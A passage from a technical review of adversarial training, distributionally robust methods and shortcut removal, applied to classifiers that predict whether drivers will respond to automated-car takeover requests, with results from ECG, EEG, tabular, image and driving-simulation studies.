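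For adversarial training, the team added one altered copy of each drowsy training record. They made the copies once, before training, with a tool that learns which ranges and combinations of values are valid. This method is much weaker than the min-max loop, in which the attack adapts to the network at every step.

| Model and window | Ordinary training: F1 before / after attack | Adversarial training: F1 before / after attack |
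|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 150 seconds | 77.3% / 60% or less | 79.2% / 79.2% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours, 180 seconds | 77.1% / 60% or less | 83.3% / 72.6% |

The attack never fooled the XGBoost model with 150-second windows. The XGBoost models with 90- and 120-second windows were the next least affected. The 83.3% score on unaltered data was also higher than the 81.6% of the best ordinarily trained model, a support vector machine with 120-second windows.

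The improvement on unaltered data may simply come from giving the drowsy class more weight, since adding one copy of every drowsy record doubles that weight. The study did not compare the results with those from adding unaltered or randomly perturbed copies. The test set was also small. If each session lasted ten minutes, 42 sessions would yield a little over 200 windows of 180 seconds, with 60 to 70 in the test set, and a six-point gain could come from about four windows.

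The improvement under attack is too large for that explanation, but its scope is narrow. The same tool generated the training copies and the attacks, so the attacks used kinds of change that were already in the training data. A stronger search without the 30-round limit might still find inputs that the XGBoost model misclassifies.

### Results on heart, brain and tabular data

Other studies use stronger attacks and take more measurements. Wiedeman and Wang trained groups of networks on two sets of electrocardiograms (ECGs), one with a single channel and four classes, the other with 12 channels and nine classes. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared several defences on a third ECG dataset, using an attack whose smooth waveforms resemble real heartbeats. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, used classifiers that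 identify which of four movements a person is imagining from electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of brain activity from the scalp.

Tabular data resembles DeepTake's inputs more closely. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested five types of neural network on five tasks, including phishing detection and survival in intensive care. Its attack preserves known relationships between inputs. It measures robust accuracy only on the critical class, such as phishing addresses or patients who died, and appears to measure clean accuracy the same way, so false alarms don't lower either figure.

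| Data and network | Clean score, ordinary → adversarial training | Score under attack, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-channel ECG (Wiedeman and Wang) | 83.8% → 83.4% | 2.8% → 53.3% |
| 12-channel ECG (Wiedeman and Wang) | 80.3% → 58.4% | 13.5% → 21.8% |
| ECG, smooth attack, F1 (Jia and Liao) | 0.796 → 0.795 | 0.532 → 0.712 |
| EEG, unaligned (Chen, Wang and Wu) | 60.8% → 56.0% | 7.3% → 33.7% |
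| EEG, aligned (Chen, Wang and Wu) | 69.8% → 73.3% | 34.5% → 51.1% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer (Simonetto and colleagues) | 93.6% → 93.9% | 8.9% → 56.7% |
| Intensive care, TabTransformer (Simonetto and colleagues) | 75.5% → 77.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
| Intensive care, STG (Simonetto and colleagues) | 77.7% → 62.6% | 50.3% → 45.2% |

Adversarial training usually improves robustness, often by a great deal. Its effect on clean accuracy ranges from a gain of a few points to a loss of 22 points. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that their 12-channel networks were too small to learn features that were both accurate and stable. Some tabular networks failed completely. On a credit-scoring task, the score of a TabNet network fell from 67.4% to zero, probably because it stopped predicting the critical class.

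The EEG result is the most useful for driver data. Signals differ between people and sessions, so the team first rescaled each session to have the same average pattern of variation across electrodes. This alignment alone raised clean accuracy by nine points and accuracy under attack from 7% to 34%. Adversarial training improved both accuracies only on aligned data. Single-step and PGD training gave similar overall results, but single-step was much faster. The equivalent of alignment for a takeover classifier would be to express pulse and pupil size relative to each driver's baseline before training.

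Jia and Liao provide a rare comparison of adversarial training with a certified method, randomised smoothing. Smoothing reached an F1 of 0.632 under attack, compared with 0.712 for adversarial training, and did not reduce performance on clean data. But adversarial training used the same attack as the test, and the smoothing figure is a measured score, not a proven bound. A published denoising defence scored 0.384, below the 0.532 of a network with no defence.

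*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) reports EEG networks that score higher under attack than on clean data, which suggests a problem with the evaluation. One network has 47.7% accuracy on clean data and 99.4% under a single-step attack. On the same examples, accuracy under a true worst-case attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attack can leave the input unchanged. The single-step attack uses the correct label to choose the direction of its perturbation, so a network trained on such attacks may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation. The paper credits its own network's results to image-like inputs, uniform training settings and averaging over several networks, but none of these would allow worst-case accuracy to exceed clean accuracy.

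None of these studies trained a takeover classifier, and no published takeover classifier appears to have been adversarially trained. The Safe-SCAD project used verification but not adversarial training. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) describes a plan to lower the estimate of a driver's attention whenever the readings fall outside the regions where a verifier had found DeepTake robust. This would make the system more cautious without making the network itself more robust.

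### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a more general version of the example in the table of weak cues. Its task has one stable cue that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many weak cues whose class means are at ±η. Together the weak cues can identify the label almost perfectly, but an attacker with ε of at least 2η can make them look as if they came from the other class.

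A classifier that is more than 95% accurate must sometimes follow the weak cues when they contradict the stable one. An attacker can therefore reverse the weak cues on an ordinary record so that it looks like one of these conflicting cases. The team proves that a classifier with a clean error rate of *e* has a robust accuracy of at most 19*e*, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when it is 96%. More data does not raise these limits, because they come from the cues themselves.

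How far this applies depends on how much a real task relies on such cues. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that, for models with linear loss functions, the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features and would vanish without them. Tsipras and colleagues obtained a robust digit classifier by ordinary training on only the well-correlated inputs. A takeover team could likewise drop its most weakly correlated inputs and retrain before trying anything more complicated.

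Adversarial training is more worthwhile the more often worst-case changes occur. With 20 weak cues in the earlier table, it lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raises robust accuracy by 4.1 points, so it improves average accuracy only if worst-case changes affect more than about 17% of readings. With 100 weak cues, the threshold is about 7%. Ordinary sensor noise almost never takes its worst form, so the case for adversarial training is stronger when someone has a motive to cheat, when errors share a cause, or when failing to detect an unresponsive driver matters far more than average accuracy.

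Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data is scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this effect most clearly for handwritten digits, but with larger training sets adversarial training reduced clean accuracy. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Yang, Peracchio and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in detecting weak heart pumping in children. The study trained models on 124,265 ECGs and, to imitate a small hospital, on a random tenth of them. For children with pacemakers and the most severe dysfunction, AUROC was 0.59 with a tenth of the data, 0.67 with adversarial training on the same tenth, and 0.69 with all the data.

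Two details of that method contributed to the gain. The team attacked only the 30% of records the network was least certain about; attacking every record lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.65. It also altered a compressed representation of each ECG, so that the result still looked like a heartbeat; altering the raw signal instead lowered the score to 0.63. The team reports no scores under attack, so its results show a benefit from regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits the training data, but do not show robustness.

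### Robust overfitting and the demand for data

PGD training often leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training records keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test records peaks and then declines. Clean test accuracy may still be improving at that point, so the usual learning curves don't show the decline. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual and occurs even when the training attack is strong.

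The standard remedy is to run PGD on a validation set throughout training and keep the weights that were most accurate under attack. Another method is adversarial weight perturbation. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and then undoes the move. This favours weights that still work well when changed slightly, which usually makes the later decline in robust accuracy smaller.

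With few drivers, the peak is hard to locate. If a team with DeepTake's 17 drivers holds out three for validation, it has 135 events to validate on. With the modest correlation of 0.1 between events from the same driver used earlier, these give about as much information as 25 independent events. At a robust accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 8 points, larger than many of the declines the team would be looking for. Averaging the curves over several rotations of held-out drivers gives a steadier estimate of when to stop.

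Robust training can also need more data than ordinary training. In the linear example, one reason is that the class means used to determine which cues exceed ε are only estimates. If each of 17 drivers counts as one independent observation, an estimated mean has a standard error of 0.24. For a weak cue with a true mean of 0.2, the estimate would then exceed the ε of 0.3 in either direction about 36% of the time, compared with 11% for 150 drivers. Even a cue with no predictive value would exceed ε in 22% of studies with 17 drivers, so about four of 20 such cues would keep some weight.

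The network may also have to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean inputs, because a boundary that is far enough from every record is more complicated. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* constructs tasks that linear classifiers can learn accurately but not robustly. DeepTake's 45 hidden units might therefore be too few. But a larger network can also overfit more easily to data from 17 people, so a team should compare network sizes on held-out drivers.

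### Synthetic, unlabelled and borrowed data

One response to these drawbacks is to train on more records. Simonetto and colleagues generated a hundred synthetic rows for every real one and drew half of each training batch from the synthetic rows. With adversarial training, at least one kind of synthetic data improved on real data alone in 16 of 20 combinations of task and network. No generator was best in every combination, but the simplest, Cutmix, was best in seven. It randomly exchanges half of the features between two rows of the same class.

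The synthetic rows mattered more as the attacks grew stronger. When the team raised the phishing attack budget tenfold, TabNet's robust accuracy stayed above 40% with synthetic data and fell to zero without it. Cutmix copies whole values where SMOTE averages them, so each row still has a valid activity. But Cutmix can pair reading with the gaze pattern of a conversation, and a takeover team would have to discard such rows.

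Knowledge of the task can make the extra data more effective. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to forecast the paths of other vehicles, combining adversarial training with data augmentation designed for driving. Performance improved by 46% on attacked data and worsened by 3% on clean data. Their method did 21% better than existing robust methods on attacked data and 9% better on clean data, so much of the usual loss of clean accuracy was avoidable in this task.

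In *Towards robust autonomous driving systems through adversarial test set generation*, Unal, Catak and colleagues (2022) focused on the inputs about which driving models were most uncertain. Retraining the models on adversarially altered versions of those inputs raised accuracy by more than 12%.

Unlabelled data is easier to collect in a car than labelled takeovers. Every ten seconds of automated driving without a takeover request gives an unlabelled record of the driver, which virtual adversarial training or the second term of TRADES can use. None of the heart, brain or tabular studies above tested this, so its value for driver data is unknown.

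Pretraining on data from other people can also help. Chen, Wang and Wu pretrained their aligned EEG networks on other subjects, then fine-tuned them on the target person. Clean accuracy rose, but accuracy under larger attacks fell with ordinary fine-tuning and improved only when the fine-tuning was adversarial. For takeover prediction, this would mean pretraining on recordings from several laboratories before fine-tuning on a small new group.

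### Setting ε with few drivers

A developer with data from only a few drivers should start from the sensor limits described earlier when choosing ε, rather than look for the best test score, because a team can measure an eye tracker's error thousands of times without recruiting anyone. Robust accuracy is always highest when ε is nearly zero, and a handful of drivers is too few to settle finer comparisons.

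Many studies instead express ε as a fraction of each input's standard deviation. This can make the budget too large when most of the variation is between people. Suppose average pupil size varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.8 mm, while a demanding task widens one driver's pupils by 0.2 mm. A budget of 0.3 standard deviations is then at least 0.24 mm, which is enough to hide the whole effect of the task. If the tracker's error is only 0.05 mm, adversarial training would make the classifier discard a useful cue to protect against errors much larger than the tracker makes.

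The labels also set an upper limit on ε. For example, one driver may have last glanced at the road 3.8 seconds ago and responded, while another last glanced 4.2 seconds ago and did not. With ε = 0.3 seconds, their allowed ranges overlap between 3.9 and 4.1 seconds, and a classifier using this input alone must be wrong about one of them at every value in the overlap. Before training, a team can count how many pairs of records with different outcomes have overlapping ranges on every input. If there are many, no network can classify all the records correctly across the whole budget, and training will probably either greatly reduce clean accuracy or produce a network that gives everyone the same answer.

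It makes sense to train at several budgets between these limits and publish both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for each. Chen, Wang and Wu did this for their smallest EEG network on aligned data. Raising the training ε from 0.01 to 0.05 of the signal's standard deviation lowered clean accuracy from 73.3% to 67.5% and raised accuracy under an attack of size 0.03 from 51.1% to 59.2%. Their larger networks generally reached their best clean accuracy at larger budgets, so an ε copied from another study may not suit a network of a different size.

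## Training for scenarios that were never recorded

Pakdamanian and colleagues proposed experiments with adversarial training because they suspected that DeepTake relies on a few frequent cues. Adversarial training does not necessarily stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts, and in most tests on photographs it has increased that reliance.

### Adversarially trained networks and backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports the most direct test, which compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same two designs. All were trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Half of the adversarially trained networks were trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and the other half against attacks that limit the Euclidean length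 of the whole change.

In one test, the team moved objects onto backgrounds taken from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. With random backgrounds, an ordinary network lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and a network trained with a large Euclidean budget lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained with Euclidean budgets and five of the ten trained with per-pixel budgets lost more percentage points than ordinary networks did. Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes, where 95% of the training birds have the matching background. All ten Euclidean networks and six of the per-pixel ones had a wider accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

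Adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, which could explain some of this. To account for that, the team divided each network's accuracy under shift by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On images with added noise or blur, the ratio was about the same for all networks. On household objects photographed in unusual rooms and positions, it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. These photographs break the usual link between object and background, which noise and blur leave intact. New driving scenarios can involve either kind of change. Rain on a camera lens resembles blur, while a driver reading a tablet in a traffic jam breaks the usual link between an object and its setting.

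### How an attack pushes weight onto a shortcut

For a linear classifier, an attack with budget ε can move the score by at most ε times the size of the weights. How to measure that size depends on what the budget limits:

| The budget limits | Size of the weights | One weight of 1 | Four weights of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change to each input | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |
| The Euclidean length of the change | Euclidean length of the weights | 1 | 0.5 |
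| The sum of all changes | Largest weight | 1 | 0.25 |

Suppose a classifier can use a genuine cue and three shortcuts that closely track it. If an attack is limited by its total Euclidean size, spreading the weight equally over all four inputs halves the damage compared with using the genuine cue alone, so adversarial training favours using the shortcuts. If the attack is instead limited separately on each input, spreading the weight brings no benefit. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training with per-input limits increased reliance on shortcuts only when the shortcuts varied over a larger range than the genuine cues, so that the same limit ε disturbed them less.

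That exception matters for takeover data, where some inputs have smaller limits than others. Suppose a gaze cue has class means at ±1.0 standard deviations and a limit of 0.3, and a questionnaire score has means at ±0.8 and a limit of zero, as in the illustrative limits given earlier. Ordinary training weights them in the ratio 1.0 to 0.8. Adversarial training subtracts each cue's limit, which gives 0.7 to 0.8, so the questionnaire outweighs the driver's gaze. Pakdamanian and colleagues already recommend excluding subjective surveys before using DeepTake on the road, and this shift in weight is another reason to remove them before adversarial training.

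A classifier can be accurate under adversarial attack and still rely on a shortcut. Moayeri and colleagues tinted small photographs slightly red or green so that the tint usually indicated the class. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint.

### Conditions under which adversarial training helps

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies cases where training on per-input attacks reduces a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. In the paper's model, each record has a genuine feature and a shortcut feature. A classifier trained on clean data determines the direction of the attack, the attack shifts every record, and a second classifier trains on the shifted records. The paper's simulations with ordinary step-by-step adversarial training agreed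 with this simpler model.

The attack lowers the average of each feature by the same ε, measured in the direction of the correct label. A genuine feature with class means at ±μ is left with μ − ε. A shortcut with means at ±μ_s that agrees with the label in a share ζ of records has an average of only (2ζ − 1)μ_s, which falls to (2ζ − 1)μ_s − ε. Whichever average is smaller loses the larger fraction. The table works this out for a linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, with ε = 0.3 and features that have a standard deviation of 1 around their means:

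| Genuine mean / shortcut mean | Shortcut agrees with label | Shortcut's weight relative to the genuine feature's | Accuracy when the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 70% | 0.22 → 0.08 | 77.8% → 82.1% |
| 2 / 1 | 95% | 0.38 → 0.30 | 93.5% → 94.9% |
| 1 / 2 | 95% | 1.02 → 1.22 | 23.2% → 18.1% |

Adversarial training therefore helps when the shortcut is the weaker feature and hurts when the shortcut already dominates. Before deciding whether to train adversarially, a team can find out which case applies by changing one cue at a time, as described earlier.

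There is also evidence that adversarial training can improve transfer. Moayeri and colleagues cite work in which networks pretrained adversarially on ImageNet did better on new tasks than ordinarily pretrained ones, despite lower accuracy on ImageNet itself. But those networks then received labelled examples of the new task, which an unrecorded scenario lacks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) cites two earlier studies showing that adversarial robustness does not carry over to distribution shifts without new examples.

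### Allowing a few records to move a long way

Distributionally robust optimisation trains on the worst dataset within some distance of the recorded one, where adversarial training considers the worst version of each record. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance *W*, the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one dataset into the other:

min over *w* of [ max over datasets *Q* with *W*(*Q*, recorded data) ≤ ρ of the average loss on *Q* ]

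With ρ = 0.2 seconds, the last glance could move by 0.2 seconds for every driver, or by 4 seconds for one driver in twenty and not at all for the rest. The method therefore allows much larger changes to individual glances than adversarial training with the same average budget.

In practice, developers usually replace the hard limit with a price γ on distance. For each record *x* with label *y*, they search for the *x*′ that maximises

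ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*) − γ · distance(*x*, *x*′)

Adversarial data augmentation adds these altered records to the training set, retrains the network, and repeats this a few times. Some versions measure distance in the network's internal representation, so an image's pixels can change greatly while its representation stays similar.

Neither method needs group labels or a named cue, but every altered record keeps its original label, which may be wrong after the change. If a driver who was reading had last glanced at the road 6 seconds earlier and responded, the search might change the 6 seconds to 60 and still label the record "will respond". That label would be right for an absorbed reader who reacts well to alarms but dangerously wrong for a sleeping driver, and we cannot tell from the data which case applies. The search, like a verifier, also cannot vary a factor that the classifier has no input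 for.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training data into named groups and minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

min over *w* of [ max over groups *g* of the average loss on *g* ]

The algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and trains on the weighted data. In the two-cue example, the groups would be the records where the shortcut agrees with the outcome (95%) and those where it does not (5%). Once both groups have equal weight, the shortcut is right half the time, so the classifier's best weight for it is zero. The classifier then scores 80% in both groups. But in a dataset of 765 events, the smaller group would have only about 38.

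Reweighting cannot improve accuracy on a group with no training examples, because that group has no loss to weight. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected real chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart came from one type of X-ray view and every normal heart from another. A network reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same link, but about 40% when the team swapped the views. Two of the four combinations of heart size and view were missing from training, so reweighting would have had no examples of them to use.

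Alavi (2026) measured accuracy when some groups are nearly empty in *Peel, Don't Whack*. The task was to tell cats from dogs after training on 8,000 images, each with four planted shortcuts: a patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each shortcut agreed with the animal 95% of the time. All four mislead at once in one image out of 160,000 on average, so the training set probably contained no such image. The table compares worst-group accuracy on this task and on three public benchmarks. UrbanCars links cars with backgrounds and nearby objects, and CelebA links blond hair with gender.

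| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Four planted shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 0.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 34.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 43.6% |
| Exact edits of every shortcut | 94.0% | 94.1% | not available | 71.3% |
| Edits by an image generator | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | not tested |

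Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Last-layer retraining keeps most of an ordinary network and refits its final layer on data with balanced groups. Both need group labels, at least for validation. Methods that use group labels greatly improve results on the public benchmarks, but they do much worse on the planted shortcuts, where a classifier could reach about 73% accuracy using the animal alone.

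Some comparisons are less favourable, even when the groups contain examples. Moayeri and colleagues note that methods for handling distribution shift gave only marginal gains over ordinary training in comprehensive evaluations, because each method tends to help with only certain shifts.

### Hiding the driver or the dataset

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove information about where a record came from. The network has a shared part that computes features, a label head that predicts the driver's response, and a domain head that guesses the driver, laboratory or dataset. The domain head trains to guess well, while the shared part trains to help the label head and hinder the domain head:

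min over the shared part and label head of [ label loss − λ · (lowest domain loss that the domain head can reach) ]

The method needs a domain label for every record, but some records can lack an outcome label, so a team could include recordings from a new car without labelling their outcomes. This would address cues tied to a particular person or laboratory, such as the habits that let a classifier recognise a driver.

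Hiding the domain does harm when the outcome is more common in some domains than in others. Suppose drivers missed 40% of requests in a laboratory that tested at night and 5% in one that tested in the morning. If the features carry no information about the laboratory, the classifier must predict a miss equally often in both, so its error rates in the two laboratories add up to at least 35%, however good the sensors are.

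An unrecorded scenario has no records to align with those from other scenarios. Features that look the same in dry weather and light rain may still change in snow. Weather was constant in DeepTake's data, so it could not even be used as a domain label.

### Counterexamples that break a cue's link to the label

If a developer has identified a shortcut, the most direct remedy is to add examples where relying on it would give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a network on clean images, then continued training with a faint 4 × 4-pixel marker on every automobile. Adding the marker to 9,000 test images of the other classes then changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% before it was trained with the marker. Its accuracy on automobiles without the marker was 48.3%.

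The team then continued training with up to 200 additional images. About half were clean automobiles, and the rest showed other things with the marker and their correct labels. A matched control used the same images without the marker, and another control used random images. All versions also trained on 5,000 replayed images per pass, so that the network would not forget its other classes. Sensitivity to the marker, which started at 0.335, fell by the following amounts:

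| Images added | Counterexamples | Same images, no marker | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 images, sensitivity fell to about 0.101 and accuracy on automobiles rose to 80.5%. The counterexamples reduced sensitivity by 0.146 more than the matched control did (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.177), and the difference was in the same direction in all five runs. More images without the marker did not help more, so the reduction depended on what the images contradicted. The paper does not report automobile accuracy for the controls, and some of the gain in accuracy may come from the clean automobiles and the additional training. The same updates did no evident harm to networks that had never learned the shortcut.

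The experiment favours the method because the team knew the shortcut, having planted it themselves, and could put the marker on any photograph they liked. A takeover team can ask a driver to hold a tablet, but cannot decide whether the driver responds. If only 5% of events contradict a shortcut, collecting 25 counterexamples takes about 500 events. Changing the staging, such as by testing tired drivers with empty hands, might raise the share to 25% and reduce the events needed to 100.

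### Fixing one shortcut at a time

Real data usually contains several shortcuts, and removing one can make the classifier worse for some drivers. Alavi proves this for a linear classifier that adds up log-odds, as in the two-cue example. Suppose a recent glance agrees with the outcome 80% of the time (weight 1.39), empty hands 90% (2.20), and a straight road 75% (1.10). A driver on a straight road has just glanced up, is holding a tablet, and will respond. The score is 1.39 + 1.10 − 2.20 = 0.29, which is positive, so the classifier correctly predicts a response. If the team adds data that breaks the link between road and outcome, the road's weight falls to zero. The score becomes 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the classifier wrongly predicts that this driver won't respond.

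The worst case still improves, with the score rising from −1.91 to −0.81 for a driver on a bend who is holding a tablet and will respond. In Alavi's model, worst-group accuracy never falls as developers remove more shortcuts. They need only remove the largest ones, until the genuine cue outweighs the rest combined. Networks behaved similarly on photographs of birds with both a telltale background and a telltale watermark. Editing only the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with misleading watermarks, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Editing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

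Varying some conditions did not make classifiers robust to changes in others. When Alavi planted eight shortcuts and removed four, accuracy fell by 42 points on average on images where only the remaining four were misleading. A takeover team that varies weather and light but keeps every hazard in the driver's own lane could see the same effect.

Edits also have to preserve the label, which is a serious problem with drivers. Changing "reading" to "conversation" in a record may make its label wrong, because the driver who missed a request while reading might have responded while talking. Alavi calculates how many wrongly labelled edits a classifier can tolerate before some group fails. In the linear model, the limit is 50% if the classes are balanced and the edits cover every shortcut. If drivers miss 10% of requests and the genuine cue is 95% reliable, the same formula gives a limit of about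 6%. When only the backgrounds were edited, mislabelling 5% of the edits reduced worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Finding the counterexamples automatically

Some methods search for counterexamples without anyone having to name a cue. Chen and colleagues, whose search for decisive image regions was described earlier, hide those regions, check that the rest of the image still shows the object, and train on the altered image with its original label. For one pretrained network, this raised accuracy by 5.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 18.0% on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys and other renditions.

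The method makes a network use more of the available evidence, whether or not the hidden region was a shortcut. In a takeover classifier, it might hide a driver's closed eyes as readily as a tablet. An engineer would have to keep it from hiding the cues that should dominate the classifier's decision.

According to *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), training on edits that keep an image plausible removed shortcuts much better than training on small adversarial perturbations. Training on these plausible edits also beat ordinary training by 12% in worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds dataset.

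Image generators can propose and make edits, but their edits are less reliable than exact ones. In Alavi's tests, using them improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, CelebA, worst-group accuracy was slightly lower. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type, so making the edits was a bigger obstacle than finding the shortcuts.

### Generative classifiers

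A generative classifier learns what the inputs look like for each outcome, rather than how to separate the outcomes directly. It then chooses the outcome *y* that maximises *p*(*x* | *y*) · *p*(*y*), the probability of the measurements *x* given the outcome times how common the outcome is. Because it has to account for the whole input, it keeps learning other features even when a shortcut already separates the classes, whereas an ordinary network can stop learning at that point. It doesn't need group labels, and the shortcut doesn't have to be identified beforehand.

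Li and colleagues trained such classifiers for images and text and compared them with ordinary networks and three methods for handling shortcuts. They chose all settings by accuracy on familiar data, because developers rarely know in advance how the data will shift.

| Benchmark | What changes | Ordinary training | Best other method | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mismatched background | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
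| CelebA | Rare mix of hair colour and gender | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | Worst group of online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers came first on all five datasets, though only narrowly on CelebA. On CivilComments, this came with a drop in accuracy on familiar data from 90.6% to 79.8%.

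A takeover classifier with a few dozen measurements may gain less from a generative approach. In the two-cue example, applying Bayes' rule produces the same weights as ordinary training, so a generative classifier also relies on the shortcut. Generative classifiers do better on the benchmarks because they learn features that ordinary training neglects. On Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label more consistently than the background does, and a classifier that has learned both can weight them correctly.

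In a scenario with no training examples, the measurements may be extremely improbable under either outcome. The classifier then compares two tiny, extrapolated probabilities, and the larger one is a poor guide to what the driver will do.

### Generated traffic and invented drivers

Simulators can create road situations that nobody has recorded. A typical program starts from recorded traffic, selects a vehicle other than the automated car, and alters its path until the automated car crashes or nearly does. If the program only maximises crashes, it produces vehicles that turn impossibly fast or cause crashes that no driver could have avoided.

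In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured both problems. They replayed each generated collision with a model of a careful, competent driver in place of the automated system to check whether that driver would have avoided it. They also counted the share of time steps in which the attacking vehicle exceeded limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes).

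| Generator | Collisions a careful driver would avoid | Time steps beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS, the team's own | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The 88.7% figure depends on which model is used as the reference driver. Two other models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and the main model's figure fell to 57.5% on roundabouts. The main model can only brake along a fixed path, so it cannot represent a driver who steers around an obstacle.

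When a driving model fails on generated video, the cause may be the traffic or poor rendering. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by also rendering the original, unaltered scenes. One driving model, VAD, had an average collision rate of 0.26% on real video, 0.37% on the rendered originals and 7.05% on the adversarial scenes, so rendering explains little of the increase. *Challenger* also discards any scene in which the car would crash if it followed its recorded path.

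Training on generated scenarios can improve a driving program. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) built a generator with an adjustable balance between aggression and realism, and gradually raised the aggression while training a driving program on its scenarios. In scenarios from this generator, the program collided 31% of the time, against 44% for a program trained only on recorded traffic. It also collided less often in scenarios from two other generators, at 31% against 45% and 33% against 46%. However, programs trained on those generators' own scenarios did slightly better on them, so driving programs also need testing on scenarios from generators they were not trained with.

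How useful this is for takeover depends on which decision the classifier makes. If it decides whether the car should ask for help, the simulator can supply the labels by running the automation and recording whether it fails. If it predicts whether the driver will respond, it needs labels for what a person would have done, which a simulator can only get from a model of drivers. The careful reference driver in Xiao and colleagues' study describes how people ought to react rather than how someone absorbed in a film does.

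A classifier trained on responses generated by a driver model learns that model's assumptions. If the model adds half a second of response time for every second since the last glance, the classifier will reproduce that rule and score well on simulated tests. It is safer to use generated scenarios as scripts for human experiments. The generator produces situations, engineers remove the impossible ones, and real drivers in a simulator supply the labels.

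### How this compares with recording more scenarios

Unlike these training methods, new recordings provide the actual outcome in the new condition. The benefit depends on which recordings a team adds. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a search program with 332 observations of an artificial landscape had wrongly ranked one region above another. Ten further observations at random locations corrected the ranking in none of 19 runs. One observation near the neglected region corrected it in 13 runs, and five corrected it in all 19. Accuracy elsewhere in the landscape did not improve correspondingly.

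Experiments have also compared real and generated data directly. In the robot experiment described earlier, filming a third object with both cameras helped more than adding generated views. Alavi found a similar difference on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 94.0% with exact edits and 80.0% with generated ones.

Pretraining on broad data from another task may help as much as a specialised training method. Using ordinary training on Waterbirds, Li and colleagues started from random weights and got a worst-group accuracy of 32.2%, while Alavi started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and got 74.1%. The studies also differed in other settings, but the 42-point gap is larger than the gain from any method in Alavi's Waterbirds comparison.

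None of the takeover studies described so far reports how much each additional scenario improves predictions. DeepTake's existing data could provide a first estimate. A team could hold out one of the five situations, train on one to four of the others, and plot accuracy on the situation left out. Covering every combination takes 75 training runs, which require little compute for a network with 45 hidden units. If accuracy is still rising at four situations, a sixth is probably worth staging. If it has levelled off well below the accuracy on familiar situations, the limit may be the sensors or the choice of drivers.

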